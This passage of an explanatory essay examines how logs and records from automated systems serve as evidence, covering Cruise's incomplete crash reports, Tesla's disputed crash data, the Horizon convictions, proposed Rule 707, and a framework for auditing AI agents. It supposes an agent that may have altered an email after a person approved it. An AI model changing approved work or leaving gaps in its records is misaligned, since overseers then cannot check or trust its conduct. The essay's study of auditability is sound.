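| 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator | A video that kept cutting out, with no mention of the dragging |
| 3 October, 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | The full video |
| 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | A written report that omitted the dragging |
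| 10 October | NHTSA | A second report with "no updates" |
| 3 November | NHTSA | A third report, which included it |

The statement to journalists described a situation that lasted less than a tenth of a second. The written reports are harder to defend, because NHTSA had asked in its instructions for details from before, during and after the crash. Cruise had left the drafting to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging when filing the first report.

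California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because, it said, Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging. Nearly all the Cruise employees at the meeting with the DMV recalled playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. Cruise had detailed records of what its car detected but no record of what it showed the DMV. A forensic search of the presenter's computer established that it held the full video and had shared its screen for over 20 minutes, but not which version was on the screen.

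Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The law firm had not interviewed any regulators, and its clients were Cruise and General Motors. But in November 2024, in an agreement with US prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

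### Who held the data in Benavides v. Tesla

Cruise's investigators had the data, but the injured parties in a case against Tesla spent years trying to get the data from their crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

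Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* traces what happened to the "collision snapshot", a file showing what the car had detected.

1. Just after the crash, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.
2. About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician there said that the data was corrupted. The technician also attested to never having switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla later withdrew that testimony because the computer had transmitted data during the visit.
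3. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered both computers from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' technical expert, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected that starting it could trigger updates that destroyed the file.
4. That October the hacker searched a forensic copy instead. Within minutes, he found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received it.

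The confirmation may have been as important as the data, because it proved that a second copy had existed. An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in the central database, but the company later said in court that it had the data on its servers all along. Those accounts are hard to reconcile unless there was more than one copy. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

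A builder can avoid this situation by immediately giving the police or another independent party a copy, logging every deletion, and suspending routine deletion after a crash. If the receipt includes a hash of the file, anyone can later check whether a recovered copy is complete.

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that a jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026 and, according to Insurance Journal (2026), wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Supporting briefs followed on 9 July 2026, including one from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*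 reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million on the figures above. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated with the July briefs, lists the appeal as pending.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

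Subpostmasters, who ran Britain's local post offices, often had only a figure on a screen to examine, while Tesla's opponents had a physical computer to search. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, used the transactions it had recorded to calculate how much cash each branch should hold. If a subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt and often as a crime. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

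Horizon's figure was an expected value, like the expected stock in Jackson's warehouse. If a fault records a £500 deposit twice, the figure is £500 too high, and an honest count of the cash shows a shortfall that looks like theft. An investigator cannot tell from the shortfall alone whether the subpostmaster was dishonest or the software was wrong. To find out, the investigator needs the individual transactions, the error reports and a list of who could change the accounts.

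In December 2019 the High Court found that software errors had caused shortfalls and that staff at the supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch accounts remotely. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

A legal rule had made the figures harder to challenge. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that it had been. Parliament repealed that requirement, which had become a burden in routine cases. This concern was partly justified, since few defendants dispute the time on a till receipt, and calling an expert witness to verify each one would be wasteful.

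But the presumption puts the burden of producing evidence on the person least likely to have it. The Post Office and Fujitsu had the error reports, and subpostmasters did not know they existed. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on changing the rule. Anyone preparing a case should check whether legislation has followed. A better rule would keep the presumption for simple devices, and otherwise require the party that controls the system to disclose its known faults, versions and change log before relying on its output.

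### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

The US federal courts are considering a different safeguard. Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would apply the reliability tests for expert testimony to machine output submitted without an expert, if a human giving the same opinion would have to meet them. The party submitting the output would need to show that the output is based on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

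The judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. As of December 2026, the proposal is not in force. The Supreme Court would still have to approve it and Congress would need time to object, so under the usual timetable it cannot take effect before December 2027.

Under such a rule, a judge would need the log to label sensor readings and system beliefs separately to tell which test applied. A dipstick reading would probably fall under the exemption, while someone would have to defend the method behind a conclusion such as "valve stuck, 98%". The proposal might not cover a system like Horizon, though, because a court could treat its figures as ordinary business records rather than as an expert's opinion.

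### Five conditions for a defensible verdict

Courts decide whether to admit a record. Whether the record can support a verdict is a separate matter, and Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions for it. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c the context in which it happened, ν the finding that it complied with a stated policy or violated it, r the chain of responsibility, and σ the protection of the record against changes. Each condition supplies one of these elements.

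In their example, an agent working for a human operator at a company looks up customer records, then writes and sends an email. A day later, the person who received it points out that it revealed information that should have stayed private. Suppose company policy requires a person to approve the final text of any email that contains customer data, and the log has three entries: a database query at 10:02, an approval at 10:03 and a sent email at 10:04.

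| Condition | Auditor's question | This log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Partly met: it has the email's text but not the query's results |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Not met: it omits an earlier draft that a filter blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Not met: it does not record which text the person approved |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Partly met: it names the operator and the agent, but not the add-on that chose the recipient |
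| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Partly met: a hash chain links the entries, but no one signed them |

The operator may have approved the email that went out, or an earlier draft that the agent then changed. Both histories leave the same three entries, so the policy finding is *undecidable* rather than "comply" or "violate". Nian and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a field that the policy needs is missing from every relevant entry, however many entries there are. Recording a hash of the approved text would settle this case. If it matches the hash of the sent text, the agent complied, and the inquiry moves to the operator who approved the disclosure or to the policy itself. If it doesn't match, the company has to explain why the agent could change an approved email.

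Missing context is harder to detect, because a log looks the same whether no draft was blocked or a blocked draft was never recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as open. The delay from recording seems manageable. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

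The claim that no agent system can be accountable without these properties goes too far. A court can order an airline to pay a refund that its agent promised, whatever the agent's log contains. Under the definition, the auditor must also reach the verdict from the record alone. This is reasonable for a policy about approvals, but Cruise's software never recorded that the car was dragging someone. For physical harm, the auditor needs a sixth item, evidence from outside the log of what happened.

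### Questions that a complete record leaves open

Even when every field is recorded, people can disagree about whether a belief was reasonable. Exponent and Koopman used the same data to assess whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent compared the taxi with a human driver, who would typically need 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the first collision and the second, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

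Koopman applies a stricter standard, partly because the industry promotes its cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided the pedestrian if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, but it did so only 0.25 seconds before. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before contact, which left no time to detect her there. To avoid her, the software had to react to the first collision, and it had about 2.1 seconds to do so. That figure is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the crash might have been unavoidable even then. All these numbers come from the log, but we can't determine from them whether a driverless car must do better than a person.

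The choice of standard matters less for the dragging, because the taxi fell short of even the lower one. Exponent accepts that an attentive human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Following the rules is not a complete defence either. Kroll distinguishes whether a system follows its rules from whether those rules are the right ones, two questions that engineers tend to conflate. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The software did what its design prescribed after a side impact, but someone had decided that the design would let a car that had just hit a person move again without human approval.

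Several parties may also have been able to prevent the same harm. The San Francisco police cited both the driver who fled and the pedestrian, who had crossed against the signal, and considered the driver most at fault. In the Florida case, both sides thought the recovered snapshot helped them. It showed that the Tesla had detected a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at 62 mph. The plaintiffs' lawyer took it as evidence that the car gave no warning that the road was ending, while Tesla's lawyer took it as proof that an attentive driver would have had time to react. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that blaming the driver had worked for Tesla before, when the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking. The Florida victims, however, had been standing beside a parked car.

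The jury's figure of 33% depends on what a carmaker owes to people who never agreed to use its product and how far it should expect drivers to misuse it, so no sensor could have supplied it. Kroll warns that investigations of automated systems often settle on "human error" even where the person had little real control. An auditor can guard against this by recording what each person in the chain knew at the time, what they could have done and how long they had to do it. In the tank flood, the operator had fifty minutes to act, but the screen read "closed". The manager who had doubled the valve's service interval had months to act and may also have had the maintenance records.
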